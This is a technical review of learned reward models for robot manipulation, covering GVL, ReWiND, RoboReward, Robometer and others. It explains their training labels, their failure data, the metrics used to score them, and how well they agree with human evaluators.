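Generative Value Learning (GVL) uses a VLM without further training. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave an instruction and 30 frames from a robot video to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked it to estimate how complete the task was in each frame, as a percentage. When the frames were in order, the percentages tended to rise steadily whatever the robot did, possibly because VLMs learn from ordered video and so use the order as a cue. GVL therefore shuffles the frames, so each percentage has to be based on what the frame shows, such as whether there are nuts on the plate.

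The prompt labels the first frame of the video as the starting point. Without this label, many videos would make equal sense in reverse. For example, a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing played backwards. The prompt, which *ROVER* (2025) reproduces, also states that the robot's skill is unknown and that a frame with less progress than the start should get a negative percentage. The VLM writes the percentages one after another, with all the frames and its earlier answers as input. When Ma and colleagues submitted frames one at a time instead, the scores were almost unrelated to the frames' true order.

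GVL gives a high score to whatever the VLM associates with a nearly complete task. Because GVL involves no training, a user can correct it only by rewording the instruction or adding example videos labeled with completion percentages, which again come from elapsed time. Ma and colleagues also expect difficulty with wiping and stirring, where similar frames recur at different stages.

Openly available VLMs did much worse at this than Gemini. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) suspected that these models understood the videos but were bad at writing numbers. TOPReward instead gives the VLM a video and a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the VLM would answer "True". Scoring longer and longer openings of the video gives a curve of scores over time.

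Suppose the probability is 0.01 near the start, 0.1 midway and 0.5 at the end. The logarithms are −4.6, −2.3 and −0.7. To show progress, TOPReward rescales each video's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which here gives 0, 0.59 and 1. A failed attempt whose probability only climbs from 0.001 to 0.01 would also finish at 1, so the rescaled scores can't separate success from failure. Rescaling also requires the whole video. TOPReward uses the unscaled score to compare attempts. Like GVL, it has no training step in which it could learn that a particular user minds spilled nuts.

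### Elapsed time as a label

Many progress models are trained on labels based on elapsed time. If a successful demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the last frame gets 1. Any recording of a success can be labeled this way without further annotation, and the labels are accurate if the demonstrator progresses at a steady pace.

For example, in a 10-second demonstration of the pour, the robot might bring the cup to the plate in 4 seconds, hold still for 3 seconds while the operator adjusts the controls, and then pour. The label would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 during the pause, even though the robot achieves nothing. A network that receives only the current image cannot fit this rise, because the images are nearly identical. If training minimises the squared error, its best prediction throughout the pause is the average, 0.55. A network that receives every frame so far can reach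 a lower training error by tracking how long the robot has been working, but it then gives credit for waiting.

The label also keeps rising through mistakes in the demonstration, for example when the operator drops the cup before picking it up again and finishing the pour.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by dividing the task into stages. People marked the key moments in each demonstration, and every stage between two key moments got an equal share of the progress. Suppose the pour has two stages, each worth 0.5. The first ends with the grasp at 2 seconds, and the second covers the remaining 8 seconds. The 3-second pause should add 0, but if the labels rise evenly within a stage, it still adds 3/8 × 0.5, or about 0.19, down from 0.3.

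The model compares a before state and an after state and returns a signed number called a hop. A forward hop is the gain divided by the progress still to be made, and a backward hop is the loss divided by the progress made so far. Moving from 0.4 to 0.7 in progress is a hop of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and falling from 0.7 to 0.35 is a hop of −0.5. Chaining these hops always keeps total progress between 0 and 1. The model also receives images of the start and the goal, from several cameras, so a wrist camera can show what the arm hides from the other cameras.

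Tan and colleagues also offer an optional safeguard against false high scores in unfamiliar situations. It estimates progress once from the start image and once from the goal image, and gives little weight to an update when the two estimates disagree. It would miss errors that both estimates share.

### ReWiND: successes played backwards

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines existing image and text networks, left unchanged, with a small new network that outputs a progress score at every frame. It needs only about five demonstrations per task from the robot's own workspace, and it also uses about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of robot datasets from many laboratories.

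The target at frame t of a T-frame video is t/T if the video matches its instruction, and 0 at every frame if the instruction is unrelated. These examples include no failed attempts at the right task, so ReWiND creates some. It cuts a demonstration at a random frame and appends the preceding frames in reverse order, with falling labels. For a ten-frame demonstration cut after frame 6 and rewound by three frames, the labels are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3. If the cut comes just as the gripper closes on a cup, the result looks like a grasp followed by a drop.

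The network needs some marker of frame order to tell a push from a pull, but if every frame is numbered, it can infer progress from the number alone. ReWiND therefore marks only the first frame. When Zhang and colleagues marked every frame, the scores on new demonstrations followed time more closely (a rank correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79), but the model became worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts (0.71 instead of 0.82). Leaving out the rewound videos lowered the figure for ranking attempts to 0.56, so those videos do help with failures.

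Rewinding teaches the model to lower its score when the robot retraces its path, but real failures rarely look like that. A dropped cup falls and rolls away while the gripper stays put or carries on towards the plate. Rewinding a pour makes the nuts fly back up into the cup. Zhang and colleagues argue that such impossible videos should do no harm, since the robot will never produce them. Their argument doesn't address real failures that no rewound video resembles, such as nuts scattered across the table. Rewinding also doesn't fix the pause, because its frames still have rising labels whenever the video plays forwards.

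When a policy trains on ReWiND, its reward at each step is the progress score, plus a bonus once a person signals success. Zhang and colleagues had a person judge success instead of using a fixed score threshold because the range of scores varies between new tasks. Since the robot collects the progress score at every step, the bonus has to be larger than the reward the robot could collect by hovering just short of the goal.

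### RoboReward: a new instruction or an earlier ending

RoboReward gives one grade to a whole attempt. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, used a scale from 1 to 5:

- 1: no change relevant to the goal
- 2: a small but insufficient change
- 3: good progress, but with a major requirement or several requirements violated
- 4: one minor requirement missing
- 5: every requirement satisfied

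They chose grades over a plain success label after simulations in which policies learned faster from progress scores.

All the Open X-Embodiment demonstrations in the training data are successes and get a score of 5, so a model trained only on them could output 5 every time. Lee and colleagues added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people set tasks for robot policies and score the results, and then created more failure examples by editing the successful demonstrations.

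One kind of edit changes only the instruction. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on the shelf, which earns partial credit because the robot did handle the pepper, or to clean the pot, which earns a 1. Language models propose the instructions, and a VLM rejects those whose grade doesn't fit. The other kind of edit keeps the instruction but cuts the video short, so that it ends with the pepper still in the gripper. With these edits, the training set has 45,072 graded videos, which Lee and colleagues used to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM.

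Pairing the same video with different instructions makes the model depend on the instruction, because the video gets a 5 with one and a 1 with another. But the robot in the video is still doing something competently, and a clipped video stops while the task is going well, so neither edit shows a failure such as a gripper closing without grasping the object. The grades are also based on the final state, so a robot that hits the bowl while lifting a lid can still get a 5.

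In an ablation, the team retrained the smaller model without any edited examples, and its average error on the whole test set rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades. On the RoboArena part, where the failures are real, the error hardly changed (0.81 with the edits and 0.80 without). Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, all from one type of robot, are too narrow and that the edits supply breadth. However, much of the rest of the test set was made with the same kinds of edit. The result therefore shows that the edits teach the model to recognise edited failures across many robots, but not whether they help with real failures on robots that have no real failures in the training data.

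### Robometer: comparisons for failures without labels

Robometer brings in real failures on a larger scale. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, assembled more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts. A failed attempt is hard to label frame by frame, because its progress may rise and fall several times. It is much easier to say that a success was better. Robometer therefore adds three losses, each a penalty for one kind of error:

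loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

The progress target for a demonstration is again t/T. The model assigns a probability to each of ten progress levels between 0 and 1, and its score is the probability-weighted average of those levels.

The **success** target is 1 at the last frame and 0 before it. Operators often keep recording after a task is finished, so the team inspected ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended.

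**Preference.** The model receives two videos and one instruction, and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. Some pairs contain a success and a failure, or a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring attempt. Others show two different tasks, and the video that doesn't match the instruction also gets a progress target of 0. In a third group, the worse video is a rewound copy of a success. Every video is cut to eight frames so that the model cannot use length as a sign of quality.

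Adding comparisons clearly improved how well the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. On new scenes, the rank correlation rose from 0.31 with progress labels alone to 0.54 with comparisons, and to 0.64 with real failures as well. The correlation between score and time stayed between 0.93 and 0.95, so a team that checked only that figure would have missed the improvement.

A preference between two whole videos doesn't show when the worse one went wrong. The preference loss also applies to a separate output from the progress score. When a failure has no grade, the progress output has no target for any frame, so the failure can affect that output only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share. The demonstrations, including any pauses in them, are still labeled by time.

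### Why failures are rare, and what edited successes leave out

Engineers collected most large robot datasets to train policies by imitation, so they wanted good examples. An operator who spoils an attempt will usually reset the scene and try again. Recording failures on purpose takes extra work. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) describes a method in which an operator guides the arm through a failure by hand, then has the robot replay the motion on camera. Engineers can instead run a policy and see what goes wrong, but then they can't control which failures occur.

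Editing successful videos takes less work than recording real failures, but a relabelled, clipped or rewound video still contains only frames from successful attempts. A policy that makes a mistake soon reaches situations those frames don't show. Suppose it grips a cup of nuts slightly too high. The cup tilts in a way no demonstration showed, so the policy's next movement is less reliable and the nuts fall out. The policy may then go through the whole pouring motion with an empty cup. The movement, the duration and the final position of the arm all match a success. To score this attempt correctly, the reward model has to give weight to the missing nuts, which it could not have learned to do from edited videos of successes.

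Simulation can produce some of these situations, but its failures depend on which disturbances the programmer chose. Liang and colleagues note in their survey that a model can learn to detect signs of the simulated disturbance instead of the failure.

Tian and colleagues argue that good reward models need data on bad behaviour, and according to the survey, artificial failures contain too few of the subtle quality and safety errors found in real ones. But *The Right Kind of Wrong* compares several sources of failures while keeping the tasks, reward models and training procedure fixed, and reports that the cheaper sources worked surprisingly well when robots trained on the resulting rewards. So an edit that looks unlike a real failure may still teach a reward model something useful about real failures.

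### Labels from real mistakes

Several designs from the second half of 2026 change the labels themselves. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, start from the observation that nobody can say exactly how much progress remains after a cup falls back onto the table, but everyone can say that there is less than just before the drop. They had a VLM and human annotators independently mark stalls, setbacks and recoveries in real recordings. Each event becomes a constraint on the model's scores within one attempt. For a drop followed by a recovery, the penalty at a moment t during the setback is

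[p(t) − min(p(before), p(recovered)) + m]², or 0 if the bracket is negative

where p is the progress score and m is a margin. With scores of 0.60 before the drop and 0.55 after the recovery, and a margin of 0.1, a score of 0.65 during the setback costs (0.65 − 0.55 + 0.1)² = 0.04. The penalty disappears once the score falls to 0.45. For a stall, such as the 3-second pause, the score has to stay close to its earlier value.

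Smooth successes keep their time labels, which the model needs. When a version continued training on the constraints alone, its scores within an attempt varied by only 0.002 on average, because tiny differences in the right direction can satisfy many comparisons. With both kinds of label, the scores varied by 0.51. On held-out failures that the robot never recovered from, the model trained on both satisfied 54% of the constraints, compared with 42% for time labels alone.

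Event2Reward adds the change in its progress score to a separate reward for completing the task, using Ng and colleagues' potential-based reward shaping. In theory, if the separate reward is correct, an inaccurate progress score will at worst slow learning.

*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces time labels with grades from large multimodal models. The models write a rubric of stages for each task, then grade every frame of successful, mediocre and failed attempts against it. The grades don't have to rise over time, so they stay flat when the robot pauses and fall when it drops an object. The training set has 16,321 recordings, far fewer than Robometer's million.

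The user of Yuheng supplies a few key frames from one demonstration and assigns each a progress value. The instruction alone doesn't determine these values. For example, touching a drawer could count as 20% or 60% of closing it. The model scores a new frame as a weighted average of the key frames' values. If those values are 0, 25, 70 and 100%, and the model gives the second a weight of 0.3 and the third a weight of 0.7, the score is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 70 = 56.5%. But the model scores each new frame without using the frames before it, so it cannot penalise a collision that leaves no visible trace. Any mistakes in the rubrics and grades also carry over into its labels.

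Labels from a single source can contradict each other too. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had a larger model grade attempts from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. In about 20% of the pairs, the attempt with the lower grade won the comparison. The comparisons agreed with human experts better than the grades did, so the method keeps the comparisons and changes the grades as little as possible to fit them. If four attempts, ordered from worst to best by the comparisons, have grades of 1, 3, 2 and 5, the method averages the out-of-order 3 and 2 to 2.5 and rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5.

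This removes every reversal from the training labels, but the labels can still be wrong. If the larger model ranked the worse attempt higher, the method adjusts the grades to fit that error.

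## Do robot reward models agree with human judges?

Current robot reward models usually agree with people about which of two attempts at a simple task went better. On delicate tasks, such as erasing a whiteboard, some agree with people little more often than chance. Researchers measure this offline, by running a reward model on stored rollouts and comparing its scores with human judgements, without training a policy. The results depend heavily on how they measure agreement and whose judgements they use.

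### Measuring agreement

**Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the model's grades and a person's. If a person grades three rollouts 5, 3 and 1, and the model grades them 4, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and their mean is 1. Grades that are too high count the same as grades that are too low, although a high grade for a failure teaches the policy to fail, while a low grade for a success only weakens the learning signal. A model that ignores the video can also get a fairly low error. If grades 1 to 5 are equally common, a model that always answers 3 has an error of 1.2.

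**Value-order correlation** (VOC) measures whether later frames of a successful video get higher scores. A model that scored each frame by elapsed time alone would get a perfect 1 on every video. VOC uses only successful videos, so it doesn't show whether failures score lower. Tian and colleagues describe it as a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, while Liang and colleagues' Robometer paper uses a Pearson correlation, which is highest when scores rise in a straight line.

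The other common measures compare rollouts with each other. Suppose a person ranks four pours from best to worst. A is clean, B spills a few nuts, C spills half of them, and D misses the plate. Four rollouts make six pairs. If the model orders four pairs as the person did and reverses two, its **preference-ordering accuracy** is 4/6, or 0.67. The **Kendall rank correlation** subtracts the number of reversed pairs from the number of correct ones before dividing by the total, which gives (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives about 0. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus one.

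**AUROC** is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. If the person counts A and B as successes and C and D as failures, only four of the six pairs affect it: AC, AD, BC and BD. Three models that each reverse two pairs can therefore have very different AUROCs.

| Model's order, best first | Reversed pairs | Accuracy | Kendall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
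| B, A, D, C | AB, CD | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| A, D, B, C | BD, CD | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| C, A, B, D | AC, BC | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The first model has the best AUROC, but a robot that carries out the highest-scoring option would choose the clean pour only with the second. None of these ranking measures depends on how far apart the scores are. A model that scores every success 0.51 and every failure 0.50 has an AUROC of 1, but a robot that uses it and stops only when the score passes 0.9 would never stop. Some researchers combine measures. Wang and colleagues, for example, average a score for individual grades with pairwise accuracy on 7,030 human-annotated samples, so a gain on one can hide a loss on the other.

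The choice of measure can change how good a reward model looks. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 robot failures and corrections. The model had a VOC of 0.73 but a Kendall correlation of only 0.10. It had learned to raise its scores as a video progressed, but its scores hardly distinguished good attempts from bad ones.

### Three reward models against human scores

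Much of the human judgement in this field comes from *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policy is which. The evaluator scores each rollout from 0 to 100 for the furthest progress it made, picks the better policy and writes down why. Evaluators choose their own tasks and criteria for preferring a policy. The first results covered seven policies and 612 comparisons at seven academic institutions.

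Tian and colleagues used these human scores to test ReWiND, GVL with GPT-5 as its VLM, and Dopamine, the model from *Robo-Dopamine*. The test had 723 tasks with two to six rollouts each. The team ordered each task's rollouts by human score, left out ties, and compared that order with the order of the reward model's returns. Its overall accuracy is

A = 1 − Σ |P| D / Σ |P|

where |P| is the number of pairs with different human scores in a task, D is the share of them that the model reverses, and the sums run over all tasks. A task with six rollouts can contribute 15 pairs and a task with two only one, so tasks with more rollouts count for more.

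On pick-and-place tasks, the three models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s, in percent, for reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use. The Kendall correlation was about 0.5 for pick-and-place and between 0.04 and 0.24 for tool use.

The harder categories are small, with only 47 tool-use tasks and 30 pouring tasks, compared with 427 pick-and-place tasks. If the tool-use tasks yielded 100 pairs, an accuracy of 57% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. That would be too wide to show which model judges tool use best, but the results would still support a real drop in accuracy from pick-and-place.

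The accuracy figures mostly measure progress rather than careful handling. Two completed pours can both score 100 even if one knocks over a glass, and the accuracy calculation leaves out tied pairs. A rollout that lifts a cup and then drops it keeps its credit for the lift, so a reward model that lowers its score after the drop may disagree with the evaluator for a good reason. Adding up the rewards for every step can also favour slow attempts. An attempt whose progress score rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 50 steps totals about 25, while one stuck at 0.5 for 200 steps totals 100. Using the same number of frames from every rollout removes this bias.

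The main evidence on careful handling comes from two videos. In one, which was from the team's own robot rather than RoboArena, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and "carefully put it on the table without colliding with the bowl". The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In the other, a robot poured nuts from a red cup and some landed outside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. The lid video is stronger evidence because the instruction explicitly said to avoid hitting the bowl.

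Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically over-reward behaviour that people reject. The videos show that this happens, but the accuracy figures don't measure how often, because a model that ranks a pair in the wrong order may have scored the worse rollout too high or the better one too low. Lee and colleagues, who built RoboReward, found errors in both directions in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When asked to describe the failed attempt, it included a grasp and a pull that the video does not clearly show.

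### Adding failures to the prompt

Tian and colleagues attribute the poor results to a lack of failures in the training data. They tested this on GVL because they could add examples to its prompt without retraining it.

| Added to the prompt | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of failures | Little or none |
| Descriptions and videos of real failures | About 8% better on simple tasks, no help on tool use |
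| Descriptions, videos and a score for each moment of the failure | About 10% better even on pouring and tool use |

A language model produced the descriptions by condensing the RoboArena evaluators' comments into short statements, for example that the robot grasps the right object but fails to release it. Failures in simple tasks, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object, tend to be obvious on video. In tool use, a failed attempt can look good most of the way through. In one example, the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper partway through, and GVL sharply lowered its scores at that moment only when the prompt included a failed attempt with scores for each moment.

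Nobody had scored the failures moment by moment, so the team got those scores from GVL. GVL scored each pair of rollouts ten times, and the team kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the evaluator's preference. For example, if most attempts gave the better rollout a total of 50 and the worse one 60, but another attempt gave them 60 and 40, the team would keep the scores from that attempt. The team then added the worse rollout's scores to the prompt.

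The experiment shows that real footage can help where a verbal warning does not. But the examples came from the same tasks as the test rollouts, so the experiment doesn't show that a general collection of failures would help with a new task. The example scores were also selected using human preferences, so if any example rollout reappeared in the test, the prompt already contained part of the answer. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of seeing failures from the benefit of seeing any scored example of the task.

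Liang and colleagues got cleaner evidence by training versions of Robometer on 1,709 successful demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and testing them on other tasks. With progress labels alone, the Kendall correlation was 0.63. Training on comparisons as well raised it to 0.74, and adding 1,929 failed attempts raised it to 0.92. On recordings from real robots, adding comparisons helped more than adding failures.

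### Other explanations for the disagreement

Tian and colleagues call for more failure data. One objection they discuss is that VLMs have already been trained on plenty of footage of accidents and failures from the internet. They reply that such footage rarely shows a robot and doesn't come with a person's judgement of how bad the behaviour was. Their experiment partly supports this reply, because GPT-5 did not improve much when the prompt described the failures in words.

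A second objection is that cameras miss important information such as force, touch and sound. Tian and colleagues point out that people manage without such data, but RoboArena's evaluators run the robots themselves, so they may see more than the cameras record. People who have only the video can make the same kind of error as a reward model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that human raters gave higher completion scores than the benchmark did in Assistax, a set of assistive tasks. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but raters often could not tell from that camera distance whether the tool touched its target. Poor sensing can explain errors about contact, but it doesn't explain why scores rise while nuts visibly land outside the plate.

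Another possible explanation for GVL is its prompt, which instructs the VLM to evaluate each shuffled frame independently. Once the lid is resting on the table, the frame may look the same whether or not the lid hit the bowl on the way. A model that follows the prompt is therefore unlikely to score that frame lower because of the collision, however many examples of failure it has been given.

Some researchers would rather have the model estimate its own uncertainty than collect dangerous failures. Tian and colleagues reply that successes alone can't reveal how often a high score is wrong. To learn that 5% of rollouts scoring above 0.9 are failures, someone has to collect and check such rollouts. Even people's confidence is an imperfect guide to their accuracy. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, high-confidence ratings were closest to the benchmark score, differing by 0.19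 on average, but low-confidence ratings were slightly closer (0.27) than medium-confidence ones (0.32), so reviewing only the low-confidence ratings would have missed many errors.

The last alternative replaces learned scores with rules that a program can check. Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for describing conditions over time, could express a rule such as "until the lid is on the table, it stays at least 2 cm from the bowl". That rule would have caught the collision if the program could locate the lid and the bowl. Tian and colleagues object that such rules have been hard to scale to the open world, though they expect rules and learned rewards to complement each other. The specification problem also returns, because someone still has to think of each rule.

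### Different benchmarks, different winners

Larger tests confirm that current models are unreliable, but different tests rank different models best. Lee and colleagues built RoboRewardBench, which contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, and had 22 VLMs grade each episode from 1 to 5. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest mean absolute error, at 0.67, and the worst model's was 1.61.

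Liang and colleagues collected new rollouts at three universities so that none of the reward models in the comparison could have trained on them. Their paper gives the total as 976 in the main text and 571 in an appendix. Each task has failed, suboptimal and successful attempts, and the Kendall correlation measures how well a model's final scores recover this order of quality.

| Model | Error on RoboRewardBench | VOC on new rollouts | Kendall on new rollouts |
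|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (prompted with GVL for the new rollouts) | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Dopamine 8B | – | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| TOPReward | – | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND | – | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, trained on its full dataset | – | 0.94 | 0.64 |

GPT-5 mini came second on RoboRewardBench but did badly on the new rollouts. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboRewardBench's five coarse grades and its focus on the final state, whereas GVL has to score every sampled frame. The two sizes of RoboReward also ranked in opposite order on the two tests. ReWiND, whose correlation was 0.01, reached 0.82 in its developers' own experiments, where it had demonstrations from the robot's workspace. The scores therefore depend on the test conditions,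 some of which favoured Robometer. Liang and colleagues ran Dopamine without the goal image it normally receives, and they used RoboReward to score individual frames, although its developers trained it to grade whole attempts.

Robometer was much better at recognising the wrong task than poor execution. Liang and colleagues tested how often it correctly picked which of two videos carried out an instruction better. It was right 97.6% of the time when the videos showed different tasks, but 82.5% of the time when they showed attempts of different quality at the same task. Accuracy on the same-task comparisons ranged from 75% to 90% across the six collections of rollouts.

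The average on RoboRewardBench hides similar variation. RoboReward 8B's error was 0.10 on one data source and 1.39 on another. The average weights all 23 sources equally, so RoboArena counts for one twenty-third of it, although it supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 episodes and most of the natural failures. On the RoboArena episodes alone, Gemini 3 Pro drops from 5th place to 18th and GPT-5 from 3rd to 11th. RoboReward 8B stays first, though it had trained on other RoboArena rollouts.

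### Whose judgement is the standard?

GPT-5 mini helped produce many of the labels in RoboRewardBench. It planned the new instructions for the relabelled videos and checked the resulting grades. For the benchmark, one person then watched each video with GPT-5 mini's reasons on the screen and accepted or rejected the grade, and the team discarded the rejected examples. GPT-5 mini was therefore tested on examples whose grades had already passed its own check. It ranked second overall but fifth on RoboArena, where the grades come from human evaluators. These rankings are consistent with an unfair advantage but don't prove one.

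Human labels have limits too, because people disagree. In *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), two annotators compared 200 pairs of rollouts and agreed on 88%. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators were unanimous on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80% in another. When three people choose between two videos and split, one of the three pairs of people still agrees, so the average agreement between two annotators was about 86%, close to the RoboGrade figure. Judging only success or failure is easier, and two annotators in *PROVE* (2026) gave the same answer for 95.4% of 1,000 rollouts.

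These figures help interpret Tian and colleagues' results. Suppose each of two annotators independently picks the truly better rollout with probability p. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.88

which gives p ≈ 0.94. A perfect reward model would then match a single annotator 94% of the time, not 100%. A model that matches such an annotator 77% of the time would actually be right about 81% of the time, and one that matches 57% of the time would be right about 58% of the time. Ordinary human error therefore can't explain the near-random results on tool use. Evaluators may be less reliable on tool use than on other tasks, but RoboArena has one evaluator for each comparison, so its scores can't show how often a second person would have agreed.

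Averaging ratings from more people gives more reliable scores. In *BOT-Scale* (2026), eight people rated 800 simulated rollouts from 1 to 5. The correlation for single raters was 0.82, and the reliability of the eight-person average was 0.95. *Eval-Actions* (2026) used ten experts per rollout, with a reliability of 0.88 for one expert and 0.99 for the average. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the raters share. For example, if a robot hand hovers in front of an object, ten people watching from the same angle may all report a grasp.

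Programmed success checks can also be wrong. *PROVE* presents an automatic evaluator for mobile robots and compares it with the success checks built into a simulator. Annotators reviewed all 8,677 rollouts on which the two disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and judged the simulator wrong in 95% of them. In HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the built-in reward function rewards moving forward while upright, even when people don't consider the movement walking or crawling.

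People may also use different definitions of a good attempt. Navasardyan and colleagues compared the judgements of RoboArena evaluators with their own score, which requires the goal to hold at the end of the rollout. When one rollout succeeded and the other failed, the score and the evaluators agreed 91% of the time. Some disagreements arose because an evaluator counted lifting an object as success even though the robot later dropped it. When both rollouts failed, the score matched only 45% of the preferences that evaluators expressed, partly because evaluators gave credit for early actions such as reaching for the right object. Evaluators also often treated two successes as equal despite retries or minor harm in one of them. A reward model that learned to match these evaluators exactly would also often overlook such retries and harm.

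A single overall score makes such differences hard to see. *Grana* (2026) compared ways of annotating 100 rollouts. Reviewers accepted 76% of annotations without changes when annotators wrote progress scores directly, and 90% when annotators marked the subtasks and the stretches of poor execution. The second method was also faster. Accepted annotations followed the protocol but were not necessarily correct.

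Navasardyan and colleagues' score, called REQS, keeps the parts separate before combining them:

score = base − harm − retries − unrecoverable

A completed task starts at 5 points, and an incomplete one starts at 4 times the share of milestones reached. Minor harm subtracts 0.5 and severe harm subtracts 2. One or two retries subtract 0.5, and three or more subtract 1. A failed attempt loses another point if it ends in a state from which the robot could not finish. A robot that drops a cylinder, tries again and installs it therefore scores 5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 4. The final score always falls between 0 and 5, and any progress earns at least 1.

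Separating successes from failures also reveals a weakness in current reward models. A human reviewer ranked 10 to 15 rollouts for each of three tasks, and the team compared this ranking with several others, again using rank correlation.

| Ranking by | Successes only | Failures only | All rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of retries | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| REQS | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
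| RoboReward 8B | 0.22 | −0.20 | 0.41 |

Robometer's overall correlation of 0.73 comes largely from telling successes from failures. Among successes, counting retries matched the reviewer far better than either reward model did. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one reviewer and three tasks. The gap still matters for training because more rollouts succeed as a policy improves, and the remaining differences are those among successes, which these models judged poorly.

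General-purpose VLMs also struggle with the separate parts. Of the eleven tested in RoboGrade, the best gave exactly the right REQS for 58% of rollouts. Severity of harm has three levels, from none to severe, and the highest balanced accuracy (which weights each level equally) was 57%, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol drafted the benchmark's labels, and people reviewed about half of them.

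Even with perfect labels for every part, someone has to decide how much each part counts. Under REQS, a robot that pours all the nuts but causes severe harm by breaking a glass scores 5 − 2 = 3. One that reaches 80% of the milestones without harm or retries, and could still finish, scores 3.2. The team used feedback from people to tune these weights, which can be adjusted for other uses. A person who cares more about getting the nuts than about the broken glass would reverse this ranking.

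## Does the score follow the task or the cues that usually go with it?

In a successful rollout, the arm makes the expected movements, time passes, the last image looks like earlier successes, and the task gets done. The scores of a reward model that responds to any one of these will often match people's judgments, so agreement alone doesn't show which of them raises the score.

A contrast test compares a reward model's scores for two rollouts that share the usual cue but differ in whether the robot completed the task. Suppose a robot has to wipe a stain off a table, and two ten-second videos show the same sweep of the arm. In the first, the rag presses on the table and removes the stain. In the second, the rag passes just above the table and the stain stays. A model that scores elapsed time or arm movement gives both videos the same score, while a model that scores the state of the table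 gives the first video a higher score.

In the reverse comparison, a quick wipe and a slow wipe that both remove the stain should get equal final scores. One pair proves little, because any two videos differ in other ways, such as the shadows or the angle of the gripper. Many pairs that differ in little besides the outcome are better evidence.

### Contrasts from real robots

Ordinary recordings contain few such contrasts, so the survey by Liang and colleagues, published in November 2026, introduced RRM-Bench-1K (RRM stands for robotic reward model), a benchmark that collects them. It has 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, with up to three cameras per rollout. None of the failures were staged. The benchmark groups its contrasts into four suites.

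| Suite | What the rollouts share | What differs | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion without its effect | Task-like movement | Whether the movement achieved anything | Higher if it did |
| Broken constraint | A competent grasp, carry and release | Whether the object, place and order were right | Higher if they were |
| Lost condition | The robot achieved something | Whether it still holds | A fall when it is lost |
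| Missing view | The execution itself | Whether the camera shows the decisive moment | No verdict, or less certainty, without it |

The suites specify only an order of scores, or an abstention, because reward models use different scales.

Annotators marked each completion, failed attempt and loss on the video of each rollout, checking suggestions from AI models and adding events the models had missed. A program then turned these marks into a record of how much of the task was fulfilled at each moment. In one rollout, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf off the table after 19.6 seconds, so the record dropped to 0. A second record, which keeps credit for every completed action, ended at 0.25. The two records ended differently in 73 rollouts, more than a third of the total.

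The survey tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs and one model that returns probabilities over fixed answers.

### Final scores are good enough to rank whole rollouts

In 28 tasks, some rollouts got further than others. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose VLM, gave its highest final score to the most complete rollout in 85% of these tasks. Flora-Rewarder, a large reward model that grades attempts from 1 to 5, did so in 75%. TOPReward did so in 38%, which is below the 44% expected from choosing at random.

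Someone could also use either model's final scores to select good training examples. Of all the rollouts, 47% were fully complete, compared with 100% of the tenth that Robometer scored highest and 93% of RoboReward's top tenth.

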